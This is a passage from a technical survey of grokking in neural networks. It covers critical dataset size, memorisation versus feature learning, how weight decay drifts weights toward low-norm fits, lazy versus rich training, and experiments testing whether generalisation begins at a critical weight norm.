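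The critical dataset size also depends on where training starts. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached a test accuracy of roughly 70%. Networks that already had the rule needed only 800 to 1,000 sums to keep that accuracy. On small datasets, these networks also reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so training from scratch had not found the best fit. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept".

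How the critical dataset size depends on network size is also unsettled. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, applied the idea of competing circuits to networks of many sizes and found that the critical size shrinks as networks grow on modular addition. For language models, Notsawo and colleagues cite the opposite result, that larger models need more data to get beyond memorising. The linear example allows for both results, because a larger network may add nuisance features, which reduces the norm needed to memorise and raises the critical size, or strengthen the shared feature, which lowers the critical size.

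Evidence from outside arithmetic is harder to get. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) looked for a critical dataset size in two collections of reviews, IMDB and Yelp. The researchers had to weaken regularisation, enlarge the starting weights and reduce the dataset to make the transition from memorising to generalising visible.

### Storing examples or storing features

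In most networks, the memorised material has no readable structure. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, made it visible in a very small model. Its inputs had 10,000 features, each of which was zero 99.9% of the time. The model compressed each input to two numbers and then tried to reconstruct it. Each pair of numbers can be plotted as a point on a plane, so we can see what the model has stored.

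With small datasets, the training examples formed the corners of a regular polygon, one corner per example, while the features showed no clear pattern. With large datasets, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the rest. Henighan and colleagues describe this as a change from storing data points to storing features. Error on new inputs was highest at intermediate dataset sizes.

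The weight norm of fully trained models changed with the number of training examples much as it changes during a grokking run. It peaked at small datasets, fell steeply at intermediate sizes and levelled off at large ones. Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same broad pattern, with the norm rising as the dataset grew and dropping quickly once the model stored features. The drop came at larger datasets than in the original experiment, and neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain why.

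Jermyn also investigated what determines the point of change. The change came once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data, even when Jermyn varied how common the features were, though the match was less clean in models that compressed inputs to more than two numbers. Stronger weight decay did not bring the change forward, as it should have if decay limited the norm until the model could no longer hold all the data points. This result counts against a fixed ceiling on the norm but is consistent with circuit efficiency, which also predicts that the strength of weight decay does not move the crossover.

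Real tasks often require both a shared rule and memorised answers. Most English past tenses follow a rule, but exceptions such as "went" have to be memorised. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study this combination in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. A rule determines most of the training labels and the rest are random "facts", so a good model must apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the facts. In a linear classifier, no strength of penalty on the squared norm gave good results on both. Strengthening the penalty made recall steadily worse, while accuracy on the rule first improved and then declined.

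Kernel methods, which here correspond to very wide networks with a fixed random first layer, did much better. One component of their representation aligns with the rule and the others can store exceptions, much like the shared and nuisance features in the linear example. But the penalty that works best for learning the rule can erase some of the exceptions. In experiments on photographs, this trade-off was much weaker in deeper networks that learned their own features. A fall in the norm can therefore mean that a network has lost exceptions the rule doesn't cover, not only answers that the rule has made redundant.

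### Room to memorise

Networks may learn rules simply because they run out of capacity to store separate answers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training language models on random strings, which offer nothing to generalise. The models stored about 3.6 bits of information per weight. On ordinary text, models memorised details of their training sample until the data exceeded this capacity. With still more data, they stored less about individual samples and relied more on general patterns.

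Limited capacity does not seem to explain grokking on modular arithmetic. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight in small transformers trained on random labels. At that rate, the 3,830 training answers in Nanda and colleagues' addition run, at nearly 7 bits each, would have filled about 15% of the network's capacity. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of transformer differ, but the network was still far below its capacity when it replaced its memorised answers.

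Song and Ye also found that whether a network memorised first depended on whether memorising or generalising was faster, not just on whether it had room to memorise. Some of their smaller transformers could have stored half of a modular division table but generalised without any delay. For each size of network, they timed how long it took to fit a random dataset with the same information content and how long it took to generalise on division. Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the network size at which memorising became faster closely tracked the size at which every run first showed a delay (rank correlation 0.988), though the delay typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. This supports the part of Varma and colleagues' account about speed but does not test the part about norm.

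Memorising got slower as the data filled more of the capacity. Song and Ye's fitted formula gives about 37 epochs when the data fill 10% of it and about 3,100 when they fill 50%. Similarly, each additional label in the linear example adds more to the norm as n approaches d. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports the reverse for images with random labels, where a network had to see each example fewer times when the dataset was larger. This held even when the images were random pixels, so memorising some examples can speed up memorising others even if they have nothing in common. Both papers' results concern training time, however, and fitting the data quickly does not necessarily keep the norm small.

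### Efficiency without weight decay

Varma and colleagues regard the reliance on weight decay as the biggest limitation of their account, since networks can grok without it. They suggest that something else, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent, also favours efficient circuits and adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why weakening the decay delays grokking but does not prevent it. Dmitry makes a stronger objection. In experiments with Nina Rimsky, well-designed networks often generalised on modular addition with no weight decay at all, and many did so before they had finished memorising. A small starting norm might take the place of weight decay in such networks, because training then starts closer to solutions with small norms.

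In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) reject weight decay and falling norms as primary explanations of grokking. They used distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The teacher had already generalised on arithmetic modulo 113, and the student learned arithmetic modulo 107 from 20% of the table. The student generalised quickly, with or without weight decay, while its norm rose. Without the teacher, it had not generalised after 30,000 steps.

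The experiment shows that a network can learn a rule without its norm falling. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, which is a comparison of two circuits' norms at equal scores, since a network's norm can rise just because its scores do. The teacher's probabilities may also contain hints about the rule that the bare answers lack, which would speed up the slow part of learning. Singh and colleagues describe 20% of the table as below the critical size, but their 25% threshold is based on networks that failed to generalise within 15,000 to 30,000 steps. Varma and colleagues saw networks generalise on 12% to 16% of a similar table after millions of epochs.

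In ordinary runs where generalisation comes after a delay, the norm usually ends up lower. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a clear delay. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median of 0.42 times its value at memorisation. This would happen if the shared rule needs less norm than memorised answers, but also if weight decay was only removing weights that did nothing.

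Researchers also disagree on whether the fall in norm causes generalisation, as *Omnigrok* holds, or results from it, as in Varma and colleagues' account. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) examines how the norm influences the onset of grokking and finds that both views are partly right.

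## How weight decay lowers the norm without changing the fit

With squared-error loss and small weight decay, training has two stages. First, the loss gradient quickly moves the weights to the set where training loss is zero and the gradient vanishes. Weight decay then slowly moves them along this set towards a smaller norm. The network's outputs on the training data hardly change during the second stage, but its outputs on new inputs can get much better or worse.

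### One path, two possible rules

The model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only on 1 + 1 = 2, is simple enough to solve exactly. With the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and the penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), gradient flow gives

dw₁/dt = −(w₁ + w₂ − 2) − λw₁

dw₂/dt = −(w₁ + w₂ − 2) − λw₂.

Adding the equations shows that the sum w₁ + w₂ settles within a few units of time at 4/(2 + λ), which is 1.99 for λ = 0.01. Subtracting them cancels the loss terms, so the difference w₁ − w₂ shrinks as e^(−λt) and takes hundreds of units of time to approach zero.

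In one run in *The Geometry of Grokking*, the weights started at (−1, 1), off the zero-loss line. Within ten steps they reached about (0, 2), where the training loss was very low. The test loss took a few hundred steps to fall, as the weights moved towards (1, 1).

Suppose instead that the weights start at (3, −1), which already fits the example. Ignoring the tiny shortfall in the sum of the weights, the squared norm is 2 + 8e^(−2λt), so it falls from 10 to 2. The model's output on the new input (3, 1) is 4 + 4e^(−λt). Whether this output improves depends on the true rule. The rules x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ both fit the training example, but the first gives 4 on the new input and the second gives 6.

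| Time | Weights | Squared norm | Output on (3, 1) | Error if the rule is x₁ + x₂ | Error if the rule is 2x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1) | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.69/λ | (2, 0) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2/λ | (1.27, 0.73) | 2.15 | 4.54 | 0.54 | −1.46 |
| 3.7/λ | (1.05, 0.95) | 2.00 | 4.10 | 0.10 | −1.90 |
| limit | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |

A smaller norm helps only where the true rule is the low-norm fit. If the rule is x₁ + x₂, the drift gradually removes the error. If the rule is 2x₁, the weights reach exactly the right values at t = 0.69/λ and then move away from them, while the norm keeps falling as in the first case.

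Kim (2026) worked out the general theory for linear models in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*. Some changes to the weights leave every training output the same, and of these, only the ones that change outputs on new inputs can affect the test error. For example, if the model had a third weight, on a feature that is zero in every input, weight decay would also shrink that weight and lower the norm without changing any output. Kim also proved that the test error can drop below its final value and then rise back to it, as it does here when the rule is 2x₁.

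### The drift in general

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that the same two stages occur for a broad class of models. They consider gradient flow on a training loss F with the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², and they make three main assumptions:

- F is smooth (it has at least three continuous derivatives) and combines ordinary functions such as polynomials, exponentials and logarithms.
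- Without weight decay, the weights stay bounded, which together with the first condition means that they converge to some point.
- The points connected to this one at which the gradient of F is zero form a smooth surface, usually with many dimensions. In every direction leading straight off the surface, F curves upwards by at least some fixed amount.

The theorem describes what happens as λ approaches zero. Over any fixed period, the path of the weights approaches the path they would take without weight decay. The drift shows up only over times of order 1/λ, so Boursier and colleagues measure time as τ = λt. On this scale the path approaches the solution of

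dθ/dτ = −P(θ)θ,

starting from the point where the fast stage ended. Here P(θ) keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the surface. The weights therefore follow the steepest route to a smaller norm that stays on the surface, which mathematicians call a Riemannian gradient flow. In the two-weight model at (3, −1), P keeps (2, −2) and discards (1, 1).

The loss gradient grows with distance from the zero-loss surface, while the pull of weight decay has size λ‖θ‖. The two balance at a distance proportional to λ. At this small distance, the gradient is almost perpendicular to the surface, so it cancels the part of the decay that would worsen the fit. The rest of the decay moves the parameters along the surface and lowers their norm.

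The theorem shows that the weights approach points where no small movement along the surface lowers the norm to first order. Such a point need not be a minimum, so the weights are not guaranteed to reach the smallest possible norm. The theorem also does not cover test data. Boursier and colleagues link the drift to generalisation through the observation that lower norms often go with better generalisation, but this does not hold for the rule 2x₁.

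Tiberiu Musat independently proved a similar result in *The Geometry of Grokking* for smooth overparameterised networks with squared-error loss. Weights that start on the zero-loss set stay as close to it as we like if λ is small enough. The argument is that gradient flow never increases the sum of the loss and the penalty, so the loss, which starts at zero, can never exceed the initial penalty. From (3, −1) with λ = 0.01, this caps the loss at 0.05. Musat also proved that the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and any direction along the set shrinks at least in proportion to the distance from the set.

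To test the theory, Musat trained small networks on modular addition and compared each update with the direction that lowers the norm fastest along the zero-loss set. The two matched most closely while the network was generalising, so the theory seems to describe that stage better than the long plateau before it.

### How the drift builds features

In a linear model, the drift only redistributes weight among features that the inputs already supply. In a network, the outputs of the hidden neurons serve as features for the next layer, and the drift can change them. A small example is the model

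ŷ = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂,

a two-layer network whose hidden neurons output u₁x₁ and u₂x₂ and whose second layer multiplies them by u₁ and u₂ again. Suppose the only training example is the input (2, 1) with target 2. A linear model would drift to the weights (0.8, 0.4), which use both inputs. In the network, the squared norm u₁² + u₂² is the *sum* of the two effective weights, and the smallest sum that fits the example is 1, with effective weights (1, 0). The drift therefore ends with a network that uses only x₁.

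Suppose the network starts with u₁ = 0.01 and u₂ = 1.41, so that it fits the example almost entirely through x₂. Weight decay keeps the output about λ/2 below its target. The gradient from this error makes u₂ grow at the relative rate λ, which offsets the decay. It makes u₁ grow at the relative rate 2λ, because x₁ is twice as large as x₂. Decay reduces this to a net rate of λ, so u₁ grows as e^(λt).

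Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, so the right answer for the new input (1, 3) is 1. The network's output starts at 6 and is still 5.8 at t = 3/λ, then drops to 3.4 at 5/λ and 1.4 at 7/λ. The squared norm falls from 2.00 to 1.96, 1.48 and 1.09 at the same times. Even this tiny network generalises after a plateau, because a feature that grows exponentially from a small start has little effect for a long time. If u₁ started at exactly zero, it would stay there, and the weights would remain at a point that satisfies the theorem's end condition but doesn't have the smallest norm.

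Boursier and colleagues showed the same kind of simplification on a larger problem. They trained a model to fill in a 20 × 20 table from half of its entries by multiplying two smaller matrices, U and V. The true table was a sum of three patterns, each a column multiplied by a row. The smallest ‖U‖² + ‖V‖² that produces a given table is twice the sum of the strengths of its patterns (its singular values), so keeping the norm small favours tables made of few patterns. With λ = 0.001, the model fitted the known entries by about t = 1, but used too many patterns. All but three of them began to fade around t = 100, and the model had recovered the true table by about t = 10,000.

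*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* extends the idea that leftover error drives growth to two-layer networks in general. Weight decay makes the outputs stop short of their targets, and the shortfall is larger for patterns with a smaller Λ, the rate at which the gradient corrects errors in a pattern. With weight decay λ = 0.01, the shortfall is 17% when Λ = 0.1. This leftover error then increases Λ at a rate proportional to λ. The derivation considers one pattern in isolation and assumes that correcting the outputs along a pattern also makes the network more responsive to it. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, regular waves in the network's responsiveness kept sharpening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time.

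Musat derived a formula for the first layer of a two-layer network. Let X hold the training inputs, W₁ the first-layer weights, H = σ(XW₁) the hidden activations and Y the targets, with one row per example in X, H and Y. If the second layer always has the smallest weights that fit the data given H, the first layer moves so as to reduce

‖W₁‖² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y).

The second term is the squared norm of that second layer. Suppose two examples have the same answer, and their hidden activations have length 1 and inner product r. The second layer then needs a squared norm of 2/(1 + r), which is 2 when the activations are at right angles and approaches 1 as they become the same. The total norm can therefore fall when the first layer learns similar representations for examples with the same answer, because the same second-layer weights then work for all of them.

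Differentiating gives the motion of the first layer in closed form:

dW₁/dt ∝ Xᵀ[(AYYᵀAH) ⊙ σ′(XW₁)] − W₁, with A = (HHᵀ)⁻¹.

The symbol ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication, and σ′ is the derivative of the activation function. The strength of weight decay changes the speed of this motion but not its path.

Musat tested the formula on addition modulo 37 with 512 hidden neurons and 70% of the 703 distinct pairs as training data. Instead of ordinary training, a simulation moved the first layer according to the formula and recalculated the best second layer at every step, which kept the training loss at zero. Test accuracy stayed at chance level for about 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000, by which time weight decay alone would have shrunk the first-layer weights to 14% of their initial size. The first layer had arranged the numbers in circles, as in the networks that Nanda and colleagues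 analysed. Features can therefore form after memorisation is complete, although the simulation assumes that the second layer adapts instantly.

Tian (2025) arrived at nearly the same expression in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* by studying the gradient that reaches the hidden layer. The output layer first fits the data using random hidden features. Without weight decay, the gradient passed back to the hidden layer then fades to zero. With weight decay, it settles at a value proportional to λ, which for small λ is λAYYᵀAH, apart from centring the data at zero. This gradient contains information about the right answers, so it can shape the features. On addition modulo 71 with 2,016 training pairs, Tian's network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero.

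### From fixed features to learned ones

Researchers had described the change in features before they had a theorem about the drift. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argued that a network groks when it first fits the data using the features it started with and only later learns better ones. In the early, "lazy" regime, the weights move so little that the output is approximately

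f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting point. This is a linear model whose features are the gradients at the start. It is equivalent to a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients, known as the neural tangent kernel. In the "rich" regime the gradients themselves change. In the network with u₁ = 0.01 and u₂ = 1.41, the initial gradient is (0.02x₁, 2.83x₂), so a lazy fit has to rely almost entirely on x₂.

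Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on a task where the target was the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. The kernel fit needs on the order of D² examples to learn this, while a network that learns features needs only on the order of D. As they expected, a network trained on a dataset of intermediate size first fit the data lazily and did badly on new inputs, then improved once it learned features.

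They controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, a tiny movement of the weights can fit the data, so the features stay unchanged for longer. Changing this constant alone could lengthen or remove the delay, both on MNIST and in the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues. In a two-layer network, doubling the starting weights had roughly the same effect as quadrupling the constant. This suggests that a large starting norm delays generalisation only because it makes the network lazy. *Position* (2025) later expressed the same idea as a ratio between the size of the initial weights and the size of the targets. Scaling up the targets or scaling down the initial weights reduces this ratio and can remove the delay.

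Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked without weight decay, under plain gradient descent, while their parameter norm rose. This seems to contradict Boursier and colleagues, who write that, as far as they know, grokking cannot occur in regression tasks without weight decay. The likely explanation is that the training loss in Kumar and colleagues' runs was low but not yet zero, so the loss gradient could still change the features. Without weight decay, gradient flow stops once the weights reach the zero-loss set.

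Lyu and colleagues studied lazy training with weight decay. In their homogeneous networks with very large starting weights, the norm at first shrinks while the direction of the weights barely changes, so the network behaves like a kernel method. If the starting weights are a fixed vector multiplied by a large number α, and λ is the weight decay strength, this behaviour lasts until the norm reaches an ordinary size, at about t = (ln α)/λ. The implicit bias then shifts towards the smallest norm in regression and the largest margin in classification. Making α ten times larger delays this shift by only 2.3/λ.

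Lyu and colleagues proved that the change is sharp. For any small fraction c, the network still behaves like a kernel method at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ, and by time (1 + c)(ln α)/λ it nearly satisfies the first-order conditions for the late solution. Without weight decay, their network on modular addition also eventually generalised, but gradually.

A 97 × 97 multiplication table, scaled down and with 95% of its entries missing, illustrates the two biases. In theory, the early fit reproduces the known entries and puts 0 in every blank. The smallest-norm fit can recover the whole table because the table consists of a single pattern. In the experiment, the training loss fell within about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped sharply only after about a million steps.

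The late bias can also lower test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues trained a network much like the one with u₁² and u₂² on 32 examples from two classes separated by a wide gap. The early fit classified all the test data correctly, but after much more training, accuracy fell suddenly to nearly 50%, or chance level. They call this "misgrokking". It has the same cause as the failure on the rule 2x₁, which is that weight decay favoured a solution that used few inputs, while the true rule used many.

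Their result explains why the early fit may generalise badly, but it applies only to homogeneous networks with very large starting weights. Boursier and colleagues' theorem applies without either condition and describes the whole drift, but it starts from whatever fit the fast stage produces and doesn't explain that fit.

### Other losses, large steps and adaptive optimisers

Boursier and colleagues' theorem does not cover cross-entropy on data that the network can classify perfectly. Without weight decay, the weights then grow without bound, which violates the theorem's assumption that they stay bounded, and the loss approaches zero only as the weights go to infinity. Musat's results apply only to squared error. Lyu and colleagues cover classification, but only for smooth homogeneous networks.

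Many networks also break the smoothness assumption because their neurons turn negative inputs into zero, putting a kink in the response. Boursier and colleagues still saw the same two stages when they trained such a network, with 100 hidden neurons, on ten points from a curve made of three kinked pieces. As the norm fell, the network's jagged fit became a simple curve close to the true one. In their table-completion problem, the perfect fits form a smooth surface only after they exclude certain degenerate points. These points include the fits with few patterns, so the theorem describes how training drifts towards such fits but not how it reaches them.

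The theorems also assume infinitely small steps and weight decay approaching zero. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* tests what happens when these assumptions don't hold by training 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23 at different learning rates (η) and weight decay strengths (λ). Strong weight decay stopped the networks from generalising, and still stronger decay stopped them from fitting the training data. Very large learning rates made training unstable. Where training avoided these problems, networks generalised after a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ).

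Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW can move the weights to a different fit. Take the linear model again, with the input (2, 1) and target 2. The gradient for w₁ is always twice the gradient for w₂, but Adam's rescaling removes this difference, so the loss moves both weights by equal amounts. Weight decay then shrinks the gap between the weights to zero. They end at (⅔, ⅔), the perfect fit whose largest weight is smallest, rather than at (0.8, 0.4), the perfect fit with the smallest norm.

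Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cautious Weight Decay* that AdamW in general appears to minimise the loss while keeping every weight within 1/λ of zero, though they cannot prove that it converges. In Nanda and colleagues' run, where λ = 1, that limit would be 1. Chen and colleagues propose a variant that decays a weight only when the optimiser's own step does not push that weight away from zero. Their analysis implies that, with this variant, the weights move along the zero-loss set until no weight can shrink without another growing. Starting from (3, −1) in the first example, they would approach (2, 0), which is correct if the rule is 2x₁ but wrong if it is x₁ + x₂.

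Adam also has its own slow drift. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that near the zero-loss set, Adam moves towards points where the loss is flatter, measured by the sum of the square roots of the loss's curvatures along each weight. The analysis cannot include AdamW's decay term, so none of these theorems applies to Nanda and colleagues' run, which combined AdamW with cross-entropy.

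## Is there a particular norm at which generalisation begins?

If weight decay lowers the norm while the fit to the training data stays almost the same, generalisation might begin when the norm falls to a particular value. Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark argued roughly this in *Omnigrok*. In their account, a network can fit its training data at many norms but usually generalises only near one, and the delay in grokking is the time its norm takes to shrink to that value.

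### The best fit at each norm

Liu and colleagues base their argument on the reduced loss. To compute it, they held the norm of the weights fixed by rescaling them after every training step, and trained only their direction until the training loss was as low as it would go. They then recorded the training and test loss. Repeating this at many norms gave curves of training and test loss against the norm.

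We can work out both curves by hand for the two-weight model trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. The table uses half the squared error as the loss and (3, 1) as the test input.

| Norm | Best-fitting weights | Training loss | Test loss if the rule is x₁ + x₂ | Test loss if the rule is 2x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 1.41 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 or 8 |
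| 3.16 | (3, −1) or (−1, 3) | 0 | 8 | 2 or 18 |

The training loss falls to zero as the norm increases to 1.41 and stays at zero beyond that, so its curve looks like an L. If the rule is x₁ + x₂, the test loss falls to zero at the same norm and then rises, so its curve looks like a U. Below 1.41, the weights are too small to fit the training example. Above it, the model fits the example with weights that give wrong answers on other inputs.

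If the rule is 2x₁, test loss is lowest at a norm of 2, and only for one of two equally good fits. The right-hand side of the test curve therefore depends on which fit training finds. Liu and colleagues call the U shape "empirically common rather than provably universal".

All weight settings with the same norm lie on a sphere, so those with norms near the bottom of the U form a shell. Liu and colleagues call this shell the Goldilocks zone and its average radius the critical norm, w_c. They took the name from Fort and Scherlis (2018), who studied a different property, the curvature of the loss. *The Goldilocks zone* described a thick, hollow shell in which the loss curves upwards in unusually many directions, and linked this shell to good starting points for training. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) later showed that the norm alone does not determine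 where this curvature appears, because dividing the network's scores by a suitable constant produces the curvature at any starting norm.

The critical norm leads to a simple formula for the delay. Suppose a network starts with a norm w₀ well above w_c and quickly fits its training data. The loss gradient is then close to zero, so weight decay of strength λ shrinks the norm as w(t) = w₀e^(−λt). Setting w(t) equal to w_c gives

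t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/λ,

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Doubling the weight decay halves the delay. Without weight decay or some other pull towards small weights, the network never reaches w_c. A network that starts below w_c has no delay.

The formula assumes that the loss gradient does not counteract the shrinking, which is only partly true. In the two-weight model, starting from (3, −1), it predicts that the norm reaches 1.41 at t = 0.80/λ. The norm is still 1.90 at that time, because the gradient preserves the part of the weights that fits the training example. The output on (3, 1) is still 5.79, when it should be 4.

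### Making ordinary tasks grok

If large weights cause the delay, then enlarging the starting weights should make a network grok on a task where it normally wouldn't. Liu and colleagues tried this on four kinds of data, multiplying all the starting weights by a constant:

| Task | Training examples | Starting weights multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a random "teacher" network | 100 | 2 | Slow generalisation with λ = 0.03, faster with λ = 1, none with λ = 0 |
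| Handwritten digits (MNIST), squared error | 1,000 | 9 | Test accuracy rises long after training accuracy |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 200 | 100 | Test accuracy stalls at 30–40%, then reaches about 75% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 1,000 | 6 | Fits the training data within 100 steps, generalises from about step 1,000 |
| Properties of molecules (QM9) | 200 | 3 | Test loss drops sharply around step 10,000 |

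With standard starting weights, the delay disappeared on the digits, reviews and molecules. In the teacher experiment, a student whose starting weights were half the standard size generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay. When the starting weights were twice the standard size, the time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts. The time to generalise on the digits was also inversely proportional to weight decay for λ between about 0.1 and 1, but with very weak decay the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts.

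These experiments show that large starting weights can cause a delay, but they are weaker evidence for a critical norm. The student's test loss was lowest at about the norm of standard starting weights. The researchers had set the teacher's weights in the same standard way, so the best norm may just have been the teacher's. The runs on molecules had no weight decay, so the formula cannot explain their delay, which Liu and colleagues attribute to implicit regularisation. Kumar and colleagues' account of lazy training also predicts a delay from enlarged weights, without any special norm. The effect also needed small datasets. With all the film reviews, the training and test errors rose and fell together as the norm changed, so there was no range of norms where the network could fit the training data but fail on the test data.

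Networks that learn arithmetic grok from ordinary starting weights, so *Omnigrok* needs a further explanation for them. Liu and colleagues propose that the critical norm depends on how the network represents its inputs. The later layers only need to tell apart roughly p sums if the network represents the numbers in order, but they have to deal with roughly p² pairs if it represents them at random, which takes larger weights. Starting weights that suit the random representation are therefore too large once the network has an ordered one.

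In one analysis of a small model of ordinary addition, weight decay first shrinks the norm until the training fit begins to suffer. The loss gradient then pushes the representation towards an ordered one, which lets the norm shrink further without harming the fit. In this account, the critical norm falls as the network learns better features, so it is not fixed in advance.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the delay from an arithmetic task. They trained the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition modulo 113, but started it at 0.8 times the standard initial weights and held the norm there by rescaling after every step. Training and test accuracy then rose nearly together. This is stronger evidence that the norm plays a causal role than the experiments with enlarged weights, because this network normally groks on this task. But it does not show that a network held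 at a higher norm can never generalise.

### Networks that generalise at similar norms

If there is a critical norm, networks trained in different ways should have similar norms when they generalise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) tested this on addition modulo 97 with six networks, each trained once. It measured the root-mean-square (RMS) weight, which is the parameter norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. In the five networks of width 512, the RMS weight at generalisation was 0.0219 ± 0.0032. The sixth network, of width 256, generalised at 0.0695.

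The individual values agree less well than the average suggests. The lowest, 0.0160, and the highest, 0.0254, come from the same kind of transformer, trained with weight decay of 5 and 1 respectively. The parameter norm also depends on the number of weights. By a rough count, the transformers had nearly three times as many weights as the other three networks, so at the same RMS weight their norm is about 1.7 times as large. Manir and Rupa recorded the weights only every 2,000 steps, and the norm can change considerably between recordings.

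They also found that networks with GELU and ReLU activations generalised at almost the same RMS weight, 0.0225 and 0.0219, although the delay was 6.9 times as long with ReLU. They conclude that the activation function changes how fast the norm falls but not the value at which the network generalises. However, the GELU network had twice the weight decay. When the weight decay was equal, the GELU network generalised at 0.0236 and the delay was 3.3 times as long with ReLU. This still supports their conclusion, but there was only one run of each network.

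Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small two-layer networks with 12 to 16 random starts per setting and recorded the norm when test accuracy reached 90%. For addition modulo 59, this norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the addition table used for training rose from 30% to 65%. With λ = 3, it stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to generalise changed sevenfold.

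Other changes did shift the norm at generalisation. It was about 63 with λ = 0.3, 55 with λ = 1 and 49 with λ = 3. It also rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97.

The dependence on weight decay is hard to reconcile with the threshold view. The reduced loss contains no weight decay, so its U-shaped curve should have its minimum at the same norm for every λ. The result makes more sense if features develop at a rate partly independent of weight decay, because stronger decay would then shrink the norm further by the time they have formed. Raising the learning rate speeds up both the decay and the learning of features, so it should leave the norm at generalisation roughly unchanged whether or not there is a threshold.

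Generalisation might instead begin at a particular ratio of the current norm to the norm at memorisation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* conjectures that networks generalise when this ratio falls to between 0.3 and 0.5. The middle half of its 14 delayed runs had ratios from 0.31 to 0.54, so at least a few runs generalised above the proposed range. At a steady rate of decay, the norm would take nearly twice as long to reach 0.31 as to reach 0.54, so the ratio predicts the delay only roughly.

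### Holding the norm in place

Observing the norm at generalisation cannot show whether a network has to reach that norm. To find out, Truong and colleagues used a norm clamp on addition modulo 59, training on 40% of the table:

1. They trained networks freely with λ = 1 and took the norm at generalisation, about 54.6, as the critical norm.
2. They started new runs from the same weights with the same training data, and let them memorise.
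3. From a fixed step onwards, they multiplied all the weight matrices by a single factor after every training step, so that the norm stayed at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 or 1.30 times the critical norm. They left AdamW's running averages alone.
4. They repeated this at four learning rates with 16 random starts each, and trained for up to 30,000 steps.

The clamp cancels weight decay almost completely. Decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor, and the rescaling reverses that shrinkage, so only the loss gradient can change the direction of the weights.

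Networks generalised at every norm, and the median time depended strongly on which norm it was:

| Held norm, relative to the critical norm | Held norm | Steps to generalise, learning rate 0.001 | Steps to generalise, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

At the base learning rate, raising the held norm by about 50% made generalisation take 19 times as long. An eightfold change in learning rate changed the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

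Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights only once, setting the norm to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its critical value, and then let training continue freely. The median time to generalise stayed within about 15% of that of an untouched run, because the norm soon drifted back. For increases, this agrees with the *Omnigrok* formula, which predicts that a 30% higher norm adds only about 260 steps to a run of about 4,000. Decreases are harder to reconcile with a threshold, because the network did not generalise much sooner even though they put it below its critical norm at once.

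*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) tested whether the norm itself affects how soon a network generalises, apart from any slowing caused by constant rescaling. Truong made four copies of a network that had memorised but not yet generalised. One copy trained freely and generalised after another 4,225 steps. The other three were constantly rescaled to hold their norms fixed. The copy held at its current norm took 7,200 steps, the one held at 1.15 times that norm took 24,162, and the one held at that norm divided by 1.15 took 1,525. These three copies were rescaled in the same way, so the difference between them must come from the norm.

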